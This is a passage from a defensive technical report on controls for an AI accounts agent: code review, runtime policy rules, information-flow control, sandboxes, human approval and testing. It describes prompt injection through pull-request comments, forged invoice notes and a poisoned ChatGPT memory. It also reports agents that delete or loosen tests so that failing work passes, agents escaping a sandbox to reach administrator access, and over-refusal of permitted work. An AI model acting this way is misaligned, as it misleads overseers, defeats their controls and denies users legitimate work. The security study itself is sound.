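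None of these figures measures how many defects reviewers missed. Rejections are a poor substitute, because in one study cited by *Who Finishes the Job?* only 35.7% of rejected pull requests were clear failures by the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) lists other common reasons for rejection, such as duplicate work and reviewers abandoning the request. Later repairs are somewhat more informative. According to research that *Who Finishes the Job?* summarises, developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but their modifications more often correct something than adapt it to a new need. Some defects evidently get past review, but their number is unknown because defects in code that nobody looks at again are never corrected.

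Code that gets little review can be insecure. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 applications built mainly by describing them to an AI system in ordinary language. More than 90% had at least one vulnerability.

### AI reviewers

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that automated agents accounted for a substantial share of the review activity on AI agents' pull requests, and that people often steered the agent instead of examining its code independently.

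The SCAN-MCP experiment gives some idea of how well a model finds security flaws by reading code. Working alone, Grok-4-fast made 126 reports, of which the researchers confirmed 64, and it found six of the 19 confirmed chains. Grok-4-fast is well behind current models, so these figures understate what a reviewer built on a recent model can do. In a 2026 project described below, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. However, a dedicated bug search gets far more computing time than a routine review, and neither result shows how many defects an AI reviewer misses in everyday use.

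An AI reviewer can also be attacked, because it reads text that the author of the change controls. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns about review agents that have access to an organisation's secrets. An instruction planted in the title or comments of a pull request can lead such an agent to reveal them. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. A review agent should therefore have read-only access and no deployment credentials. OWASP also advises against letting an AI system's approval replace a person's. This is sound advice for the payment tool even if the AI reviewer finds more bugs, because a person can be held responsible and does not follow instructions hidden in a comment.

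### What merge rules, tests and separate approval guarantee

The service that hosts the code can refuse to merge a change until certain conditions hold. For the payment tool, the company might use these:

```
merge(change) only if
      someone other than the agent and the developer who ran it
      has approved this exact version
  and the owner of every protected file in the change has approved it
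  and all required tests pass
  and a person has approved every deleted or altered test
```

The hosting service, rather than the model, evaluates these conditions, so the agent can't get past them by persuasion. This holds only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to approve changes or edit the rules. An agent using a senior developer's login may be able to do both.

The first condition guarantees that a second person approved the change, but not that they read it properly. According to OWASP, agents often edit files unrelated to the request, and reviewers who concentrate on the requested change overlook the other edits. OWASP calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding, although it gives no figures. The second condition is meant to reduce this risk. If an agent repairing the payment tool also alters the deployment script, the script's owner has to approve the change.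 Protected files should include build scripts, deployment settings and the instruction files that steer coding agents, since a change to an instruction file affects everything the agent writes afterwards.

Tests guarantee that the program produced the expected results for the inputs somebody chose. They are weaker evidence when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests. OWASP warns that agents sometimes get a failing test to pass by deleting it, by loosening it, or by rewriting it so that it expects the faulty result. For the payment tool, a loosened test could look like this:

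```
before:  assertEquals(account_on_file, payment.account)
after:   assertNotNull(payment.account)
```

The first version fails if the money goes to any account except Harlow Print's, while the second passes with any account number, including a thief's. Both show a green tick, so a reviewer who looks only at the test results can't tell them apart. OWASP recommends that people write the tests for security-critical functions themselves, and that an automatic check flag any pull request in which an agent removes tests or reduces the number of assertions.

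### Harm done before the review

All these rules control what enters the product, but not what the coding agent does while writing it. Jha and colleagues divide coding tools into six levels of autonomy and mark two changes as important for security. At level 3, the agent begins to run commands, so a mistake can immediately affect the developer's machine. At level 4, people stop approving individual steps and see only the finished result, such as a pull request.

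Suppose the agent installs a package to check account numbers in the payment tool. Models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and OWASP reports that attackers watch for these invented names and register malicious packages under them. Many packages run a script with the developer's permissions during installation. A reviewer who notices the unfamiliar name and rejects the pull request keeps the package out of the product, but by then the script may have copied every credential on the machine.

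The company therefore also has to limit what the coding agent can do while it works. OWASP advises running it in an isolated environment, blocking network access that the task doesn't need, and giving it short-lived credentials for the task instead of the developer's own. The environment should not contain production credentials, such as the working bank key.

No one reviews the script in case 4, because the accounts agent writes it, runs it and may delete it within a few seconds, without opening a pull request. Reviewers can only decide beforehand whether the harness should offer a shell tool, which an agent that pays invoices seldom needs.

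### What machine-checked proofs add

A formal proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, not just the ones tested. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The proof then shows that this statement follows from the program's instructions, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step.

Until recently, formal verification took years of expert work, which ruled it out for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it generated inputs to try to make it crash. Smith (2026) gives the size of the result in the title *Claude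 Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

The specifications came from existing tests. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, the researchers converted the OSS-Fuzz tests into formal statements automatically, and Claude then proved them for the compiled programs. In simplified form, each statement is:

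```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB:
    run(program, x) ends normally,
    with no crash, memory error or failed assertion
```

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees apply to a modelled computer running Linux on a RISC-V processor and cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the OSS-Fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured files.

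No one could review 180 million lines of proof, but no one has to, because a proof checker does it automatically. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) had argued the year before that proofs suit language models well because the checker rejects any nonsense a model produces and the model has to try again. Code written by an agent could in principle arrive with a proof, and the reviewer could then focus on the specification instead of the code.

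Mistakes can then go unnoticed in the specification. The proofs for the 123 libraries rule out crashes and memory errors at the tested entry points, which removes many of the ways attackers could take over a program. They don't establish that the program does what its users want. The malicious Postmark package could have met a no-crash specification, because it could send blind copies without crashing.

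A specification for the payment tool could go further:

```
for every request q and every state s of the company's records:
    if create_payment(q) pays in state s, then
        account paid = the account on file for the supplier of invoice(q)
    and amount paid  = the approved amount of invoice(q)
    and invoice(q) was still unpaid in s
```

A proof of this statement would hold for all 10^13 sequences of tool calls, because it covers every request in every state, however the agent got there. It would rule out a payment to the thief's account and a second payment of the same invoice, as long as every payment goes through this tool. The company's records would still have to be correct. If another tool let the agent edit supplier accounts, the agent could change Harlow Print's account number first and then make a payment that satisfies the specification. The proof also wouldn't show that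 the employee wanted this invoice paid. To show that, the tool would need a record of the task, and the specification would have to refer to it.

### The six cases

These answers apply to a company where people other than the author review the harness and the tools. The company also analyzes chains of tools, installs outside packages at a fixed version, and reviews every update to them.

| Case | Does code review stop it? | Why |
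|---|---|---|
| 1. Deletes a supplier record | In part | Reviewers can remove the deletion function. If it stays, the code does not show when the agent will use it. |
| 2. Pays the wrong account | In part | Reviewers can require the payment tool to take the account from the supplier records. The agent can still choose the wrong invoice. |
| 3. E-mails bank details outside the company | In part | Chain analysis can reveal the route, and the e-mail tool can limit the recipients. A permitted recipient can still receive the wrong details. |
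| 4. Acts by an unseen route | In part | Reviewers can remove the shell tool. If it stays, the agent runs its script before anyone can read it. |
| 5. A tool changes after approval | In part | A review of the update would catch an added recipient in an installed package, but not a change on the supplier's own server. |
| 6. Renews a subscription | No | The payment code works as its developers intended, and nothing in it distinguishes a new contract from a routine bill. |

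## Adding checks at the moment of action

None of the four controls checks whether a payment the accounts agent requests belongs to its task, given the payment details and the agent's earlier actions. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should check this at each tool call, because that is where identity, intent, permission and the origin of the data come together. In their review of 89 sources, they name runtime enforcement as one of the main unresolved gaps.

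### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three universities and two security groups, argues that designers must treat the model as an untrusted component, just as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A check outside the model, called a reference monitor, blocks a forbidden action whether it results from a planted instruction, a mistake or a misaligned goal. The parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure, called the trusted computing base, are the monitor, the policy, the sandbox and the host operating system, but not the model.

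The researchers draw on five established principles:

- Least privilege, which narrow OAuth scopes also serve.
- Tamper resistance: the agent and outside content can't alter the trusted computing base.
- Complete mediation: the monitor checks every request, and no route goes around it.
- Secure information flow: sensitive data doesn't reach places the policy forbids, even if the agent had permission to read it.
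- The human weak link: the design allows for users who misread prompts, administrators who misconfigure policies and developers who write bugs.

They then classified eleven published attacks on agents by the principles each one violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, six violated least privilege and three violated complete mediation. In one attack, an instruction in a document was saved to the memory feature of ChatGPT's macOS app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. Outside text had altered a store of trusted preferences, and private data had left through a channel nobody was checking. The classification shows that the principles describe these attacks well, but because it was done afterward, it doesn't show that a designer would have found each gap in advance.

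### A rule for one payment

A runtime policy check is a rule that a program outside the model evaluates on each proposed action, before the action takes effect. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a language for such rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, with conditions on its arguments. In simplified form, a rule for the payment to Harlow Print could be:

```
allow create_payment when {
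      invoice  == "4417"
  and amount   == 1840.00
  and currency == "EUR"
  and account  == (Harlow Print's account in the supplier records)
}
```

The checker tries the rules that forbid a call, then those that allow it, and blocks any call that matches no rule. In case 2, the forged note leads the agent to request a payment to the thief's account. The invoice, amount and currency match but the account doesn't, so the checker blocks the payment. In case 3, the agent calls the e-mail tool to send bank details to an outside address. The policy has no rule for that tool, so the checker blocks the call. By default the agent receives an error message and can carry on with its task, but the company can choose to end the run or ask a person instead.

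The checker only compares values, so no wording in the note can change the result. However, like PAuth, it doesn't prevent a second payment of the same invoice, and like a gateway, it covers only the calls that pass through it.

A company can write such rules for a general-purpose policy engine like the open-source Open Policy Agent (OPA) or Amazon's Cedar. The harness sends the engine a structured description of the caller, the action and its details, and the engine returns a decision. Shi and colleagues consider existing policy languages a poor fit for agents because agents' permissions have to change during a task. For a fixed rule like the one above, either engine would work if the harness also supplied the account on file.

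Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many harmless tasks as without it. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

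### Who writes the policy

Someone has to know what a task requires before they can write an exact rule for it. Shi and colleagues think it impractical to write policies by hand for every request, so they have a language model do it:

1. The model reads the user's task and the list of tools, and writes an initial policy.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need a change. It doesn't see the tool's reply at this stage.
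3. If a change seems necessary, the model reads the reply and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, then:

```
if A(new) ⊆ A(old):   apply the new policy automatically
otherwise:            ask for approval
```

If a planted instruction persuades the model to allow outgoing e-mail, the solver detects the wider permission and requests approval. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. The main tests approved every request automatically, to imitate a careless user, so Progent reached the 1.0% without human help. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

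The solver doesn't protect against the forged note in case 2, though. Suppose the initial policy allows payment of invoice 4417 to any account, because the employee named none. The agent reads the invoice, and the policy-writing model narrows the rule to the account number in the note. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so the solver accepts it without anyone's approval, and the agent can now pay only the thief's account.

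Models can also write incorrect policies when no attacker is involved. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a study in which leading models omitted permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Making such a model stricter or more lenient would reduce one error and increase the other. Writing policies by hand is also error-prone, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

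Zabolotnii also tested a scheme for coding agents in which an action goes ahead only if it passes every mandatory check. A model from another vendor wrote 124 new cases blind. Of these, 79 contained a fault, and the scheme allowed 35 of the 79. It had no detector for the faults in those 35 cases, and no rule for combining check results can make up for a missing detector.

Letting users write their own permission policies may work less well than asking them about every action. In the initial sample of 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), user-written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than prompts for each action. Only 16 participants wrote policies, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 10 to 40 points.

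*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for a translator that turns instructions into formal policies and verifies that the policies agree with the instructions on every decision. The paper treats this as an open problem because ordinary language is too ambiguous to check directly. PAuth, which also derives rules from the user's task, has the same difficulty.

For routine payments, a simpler solution is for the company to write the payment rule once as a template and have conventional code fill in the details from the company's own records. Finance staff can read and correct the template, and no model has to write anything. The template won't help with open-ended tasks.

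### Following the data

Even a good template doesn't fully cover case 3. If the company adds a rule that lets the agent write to Harlow Print with questions, the rule limits who receives the message but not where its text comes from, so the agent could still send Harlow Print another supplier's bank details.

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as the set of people who may read it. If a model produces z from x and y, then z gets the stricter label of each kind:

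```
integrity(z) = trusted, if x and y are both trusted
               untrusted, otherwise
readers(z)   = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two rules that they consider sufficient for most practical situations:

```
trusted action:   allow the call if the context behind it and
                  its important arguments are trusted
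permitted flow:   allow send(R, d) if R ⊆ readers(d)
```

Here R is the set of recipients and d is the data. In case 2, the forged note comes from outside the company, so its account number is untrusted and the trusted-action rule blocks the payment. An account number from the supplier records would pass. In case 3, the permitted readers of Harlow Print's bank details might be the finance staff, the payment service and Harlow Print. The unknown address isn't among them, so the permitted-flow rule blocks the message. The rule would also block a message that gave Harlow Print another supplier's details.

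Kolluri and colleagues let an outgoing message pass if it satisfies either rule, so that users can release private data deliberately. If an agent mistakenly e-mailed bank details before reading anything untrusted, the message would therefore pass. To stop case 3, a company should always require permitted flow for bank details.

However, once the model reads an invoice, its whole context is labelled untrusted, and the trusted-action rule would block even the correct payment. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted replies in variables. The main model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. It can also use a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract a particular item. The accounts agent could then make the payment without its main model reading the supplier's notes. The main model can open a variable if necessary, but its context then becomes untrusted.

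CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, separates the two models more strictly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a privileged model plans the work and a quarantined model handles untrusted data. The privileged model writes the plan as a program, and an interpreter runs it and tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and allows or denies the call. A note on the invoice can't add a step, because the program is finished before the agent reads the note. For the same reason, CaMeL can't carry out a task whose steps depend on what the agent finds.

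CaMeL's policies can express conditions that simple labels can't, but *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's security depends on somebody writing each tool's policy correctly. The policies also check one call at a time, while *CaMeLoT* proposes rules that cover the whole run.

### What flow control costs

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every planted instruction in AgentDojo, but at the expense of completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report that strict flow policies have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on the banking tasks. The loss may be greater when the work is less predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several kinds of defence on tasks that require the agent to adapt as it goes, and with every defence built on GPT-4o, the agent completed far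 fewer tasks than the undefended model.

Part of this loss comes from how researchers measure it. Kolluri and colleagues note that tests of flow control usually count a task as failed if any step would need human approval, but treat every action by the undefended agent as already approved. In practice, companies that use undefended agents often ask people to approve each important action. Flow control can reduce the number of approvals, since a person only has to decide the cases the policy doesn't settle.

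Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that takes the labels and policies into account when it plans. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, Prudentia can prompt the user once to endorse the e-mail as trusted instead of requesting ten approvals. It reduced approvals on AgentDojo by up to 1.9 times compared with FIDES. But an endorsement covers the whole text, so an employee who endorses invoice 4417 without noticing the forged note removes the protection in case 2.

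Developers can also make mistakes in the tracking. Garby and colleagues describe two leaks in CaMeL. In one, a program sets a public variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The other leak comes from a loop, outside the tracked code, that retries blocked programs. An attacker can learn one bit of a secret from whether the policy blocks each attempt. Garby and colleagues built a harness with a machine-checked proof that its interpreter tracks flows correctly. On the banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, and the agent was about as useful as CaMeL without its policy checks.

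### Checking an action against the run's history

Flow labels can also help check sequences in which every step looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a task close to case 3. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the violation is visible only in the file's history.

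Their monitor records which data went into each file and compares the effect of a proposed action with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown". The researchers ran two small open models with and without the monitor blocking violations and unknowns:

| Model | Monitor blocks | Attacked runs that did harm (of 120) | Harmless runs completed (of 120) |
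|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 52 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 7 | 106 |

Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds, or about five seconds in a run with 200 tool calls. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of those steps. This fits the formal result that checking single calls can't detect combined actions. With an incomplete record, the monitor caught 51, and blocking every unknown reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so these rates may not carry over to a real finance department.

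### Containing what the checks can't see

The checks above work on tool calls, so they reveal little about a script the agent writes and runs, as in case 4. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network connections such a script can use. *Flowsh* (2026) goes further by applying flow labels inside the agent's shell, which systems like FIDES and CaMeL don't cover. OpenAI points out that a harness doesn't provide isolation by itself, so companies shouldn't assume their agent already runs in a sandbox.

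Sandboxes take work to maintain because, as Anthropic notes, every new capability needs its own configuration. A sandbox also leaves permitted routes such as e-mail open to misuse, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. A firewall's outbound rule has the same weakness.

A more fundamental objection is that sufficiently capable agents will break out of any sandbox. The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face gives this some support. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the agents had no direct internet access but could use a shared service for downloading software packages. That service could send requests to other sites for them. The agents could also store data in it, which let supposedly isolated runs communicate. They eventually gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster without direction from an outside attacker.

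The researchers attribute the escape to incomplete mediation and reject the conclusion that containment can't work. Their diagnosis is convincing for this incident, but the incident also shows that complete mediation is hard when a sandbox depends on large, general-purpose services. A company should treat every service its agents share as part of the boundary.

### Asking a person

Some decisions still need a person, such as whether to sign a new contract. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and approve low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The designer sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The accounts agent could read an invoice or make a payment that matches the template without a person's approval, but it would need approval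 for a new payee or a subscription renewal.

If people have to approve too many prompts, they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the second model in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

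Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the automated alternative. The testers also worked in a practice environment, with no code of their own at risk. An employee might be more careful with a real payment, especially if the agent asks only once or twice a day.

Other research suggests that frequent approvals mean little. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to file damage in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, whatever the script contains.

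Better prompts help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four designs:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
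| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Even with the best design, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they would probably be less alert in an office where almost every request is harmless.

For case 2, a useful prompt would tell the employee that the payment goes to an account other than the one on file. The approval should also apply only to the exact action the employee saw. Zabolotnii's scheme cancels an approval if the input, the context or the rules change before the action takes place.

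### Whether better models reduce the need

Many of these controls would matter less if models ignored planted instructions, and recent models nearly do in some tests. In the evaluation by Trajectory Labs, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time, even without auto mode or other added safeguards. On this evidence, Anthropic can reasonably argue that a good model with an automated reviewer is safer than a tired person clicking "approve".

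The same evaluation is a reason not to rely on the model alone. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with its own automated reviewer, so a company that changes models could lose most of its protection without changing anything else. The attackers had refined their attacks against an older Claude model, not the ones in the test. The evaluation also doesn't measure how often agents overstep when there is no attacker, which Zhang and colleagues found to be more common than overstepping under planted instructions. A model that ignores every planted command may still treat a false account number on an invoice as correct.

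*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models reduce the burden on other defences, but argues that the model should not be the only boundary, because instructions are ambiguous and a model's behaviour can vary. Progent's results suggest that better models and other defences work well together. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

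Better models therefore justify fewer approval prompts and looser rules for actions that are easy to undo. Payments should keep an exact rule, because they are hard to reverse and the rule takes little effort to write. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The six cases against all the controls

In the table, "stopped" means the control blocks the case whatever the model decides, "limited" means it blocks some versions of the case or reduces the damage, and "missed" means it has no useful effect. The entries for the four original controls assume the configurations described in their sections. The entries for the added controls assume that the company uses exact payment rules filled in from its own records, always requires permitted flow for bank details, and blocks network connections from the sandbox by default. They also assume that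 a person approves deletions, new commitments and any payment the rules don't cover.

None of the controls fully stops case 4 or case 5. The company can avoid case 4 by not giving the agent a shell tool, but it cannot prevent a hidden change on a supplier's server.

| Case | OAuth scopes | API firewall | Prompt linting | Code review | Policy rules | Flow control | Sandbox | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
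| 1. Deletes a supplier record | Stopped | Stopped | Limited | Limited | Stopped | Limited | Missed | Limited |
| 2. Pays the wrong account | Missed | Missed | Missed | Limited | Stopped | Limited | Missed | Limited |
| 3. E-mails bank details outside the company | Missed | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Stopped | Missed | Limited |
| 4. Acts by an unseen route | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
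| 5. A tool changes after approval | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Missed | Limited | Missed |
| 6. Renews a subscription | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Limited | Missed | Limited |

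## Testing whether the controls hold

The ratings in the last table apply only if every control works as configured. To find out whether its controls do, a company has to attack a copy of its deployment and check what happens.

### A test procedure

1. Copy the deployment, keeping the same model, prompts, tools and rules but using test accounts and invented suppliers. Record the version of every part.
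2. Write test cases in pairs that differ in one detail, so that the task permits the action in one half and not in the other. For example, invoice 4417 could arrive once with Harlow Print's own account number and once with a thief's.
3. Send each control a request that it must refuse. Toyoda and colleagues did this before every guardscope measurement, because a control that has started may not be enforcing its rules yet.
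4. Test each control with the others switched off. Besides running the agent, send the forbidden requests directly to the control, since the model may never choose to make them. For linting and code review, submit a skill with a planted instruction and a code change with a planted defect.
5. Switch on all the controls and run the same cases again.
6. Ask people who know the rules to try to get around them.

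The testers should restore the records before every run, as Hagverdiyev did, so that one payment can't affect the next result.

Testing only the complete system can hide a broken control. If the model ignores the forged note, no money reaches the thief even if the gateway is broken. But testing the controls only one at a time would miss conflicts like the one Gore found between a content filter and a skill scanner.

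For each case, the testers should record four facts separately:

| Fact | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Did the model request a forbidden action? | The harness's record of tool calls |
| Did a control evaluate the request, and what did it decide? | The control's decision log |
| Did the action take effect? | The affected system, such as the payment ledger or the recipient's mailbox |
| Did the agent or a control refuse legitimate work? | The permitted half of the pair |

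A single "attack success rate" combines the first three. In the paired-replay experiment, some forbidden requests failed even under the broad token, and someone looking only at the final outcome might have credited the token with stopping them.

### Checking the affected system

A control's log may omit requests that the control failed to check. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) sent the same cases through four checkpoints meant to consult one policy service: a wrapper in the agent's code, an MCP gateway, a network proxy and a hook that a coding agent calls before it uses a tool. The other three checkpoints matched the wrapper in all 1,865 comparisons that Shaw could make. But in five further cases, the hook couldn't process a very large whole number in the request, so it never consulted the service, which would have refused the call. Under the default setting, the hook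 neither stopped the call nor recorded a decision, and the only trace was a higher count of missing records.

Shaw also broke the checkpoints on purpose. In 217 cases, a checkpoint dropped the arguments of a request before sending it to the policy service for a decision. The decision stayed the same in 97 of these cases, so the fault showed only when Shaw compared the agent's request with the one the policy service received. A gateway that loses account numbers like this would seem to work until the company added a rule about accounts.

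A rule can also be in place but fail to apply. When the MCP gateway supplied no destination, the policy service treated its list of permitted destinations as "not applicable" and allowed the call. Testers should therefore trigger every rule at every checkpoint the company relies on. These faults are examples of what to look for, but Shaw built the system and its tests and studied no other system, so the study doesn't establish how common they are.

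### Mislabelled outcomes

The program that scores the test can be wrong too. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their own earlier experiment, in which four small open models used tools with either clean descriptions or descriptions containing planted instructions. Their scoring program had access to the type of description used in each run. If an agent used two tools as its task permitted, the program could record a harmless completion when the descriptions were clean and a successful attack when they contained planted instructions.

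Of 70 results labelled as successful attacks or hijack attempts, 58 were authorized completions. Rescoring confirmed three transfers of protected data and one other unauthorized message.

Other errors could have made the agents look safer than they were. In 84 of 180 distinct requests, including all 45 sent to one model, the output didn't meet the test's format, so nobody could tell whether the model had resisted. Counting those outputs as resistance would have given that model a perfect score. The records listed several defences, but the prompts were the same whichever defence a run was supposed to use, so the experiment couldn't show whether any of them worked.

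Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple check. Let B be the record of what the agent did, T the label for the test condition and f the scoring rule. For any two labels:

```
f(B, T₀) = f(B, T₁)
```

If relabelling a finished run changes its score, the score depends on the label as well as the agent's behaviour. A scoring rule can pass this check and still be wrong. Two reviewers who didn't know the labels agreed with each other on all 96 interpretable cases but disagreed with the corrected rule on four.

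### Stated permissions and refused work

An agent that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of forbidden requests. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SUDOBENCH*, avoided this by using 135 pairs to measure whether models respect stated permissions when nothing else enforces them. The two halves of a pair have the same user request, document and tool. They differ in one field supplied by the harness, such as whether the document's author is a verified colleague or which actions the user may take. The model has to act in one half and decline in the other. These are the averages for ten models:

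| Condition | Pairs with both halves correct | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization information | 5.8% | 61.0% | 40.2% |
| Verified source and permissions stated | 49.3% | 62.9% | 85.5% |
| The same, with a perfect outside check | 62.9% | 62.9% | 100% |

In the first row, the two halves looked identical to the model, so the 5.8% reflects chance. Many agents work under this condition. Siu and colleagues inspected four related open-source harnesses, and none told the model what the user was allowed to do.

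Stating the permissions made the models decline far more forbidden requests, but they still carried out about one in seven. It made little difference to how many permitted requests they completed. A perfect outside check, whose results the researchers calculated from the second row, can't increase that number because it can't carry out a call the model never makes. In a review of 500 failures on permitted requests, the most common reason models gave was that the data was sensitive.

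The tests date from April and May 2026, so newer models may do better. The test harness caused some failures by stopping each run after five turns. Excluding the runs that reached this limit raises completion from 62.9% to 66.7%. Even so, the results support enforcing permissions outside the model. A company should also expect some refusals of legitimate work that no added control will fix.

Testers should also check what an agent reads. In 78.3% of 1,115 violations in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), the agent read protected data before checking whether it was allowed to. That share depends on the tasks, 42% of which restricted reading, but a test that covered only payments and e-mails would have missed all of these violations.

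### What zero failures prove

A clean test result puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The probability of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%. For 634 trials:

```
(1 − p)^634 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/634) ≈ 0.0047
```

Zero failures in 634 trials is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 0.47%. If the true rate were any higher, zero failures would occur less than 5% of the time. At 0.47%, an attacker who could keep making independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding within about 147 of them.

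Ruling out lower failure rates takes many more trials. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, requires 29 trials without a failure to rule out a rate of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. By the same formula, ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials.

The 634 adversarial calls come from AuthBench, where PAuth blocked all of them. But Sharma and colleagues made those calls by altering only 100 tasks, and five shopping tasks supplied 104 of the calls. A server that misreads a task may misjudge every call based on it. If only the 100 tasks count as independent, the bound rises to 2.95%, more than six times as high.

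The experiment that Ahmed and Abbas audited is a more extreme example. It had 10,200 recorded runs, but most repeated an identical request with randomness switched off. The experiment did find failures, but if it had been clean, the bound would have depended heavily on what counts as a trial:

| What counts as one trial | Trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each recorded run | 10,200 | 0.03% |
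| Each distinct request to a model | 180 | 1.7% |
| Each distinct task | 15 | 18.1% |

A company should therefore report every zero-failure result with the number of trials and the upper bound on the failure rate. *CAGE* (2026), which uses a slightly more cautious formula, gives a bound of 1.26% for 0 failures in 300 trials and 13.8% for 0 in 24. Zabolotnii uses intervals and statistical tests only to describe the hand-built cases, because they are not a random sample of real cases.

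Trials can also depend on one another when a model recognises that it is being tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that if the model then uses one strategy for the whole test, more trials reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

These statistics matter most for models and filters, whose decisions can vary. A rule that compares an account number with the supplier records always returns the same result for the same values. Repeating one payment a thousand times would add little, so testers should focus on trying unusual values and looking for ways around the rule.

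### Attackers who adapt

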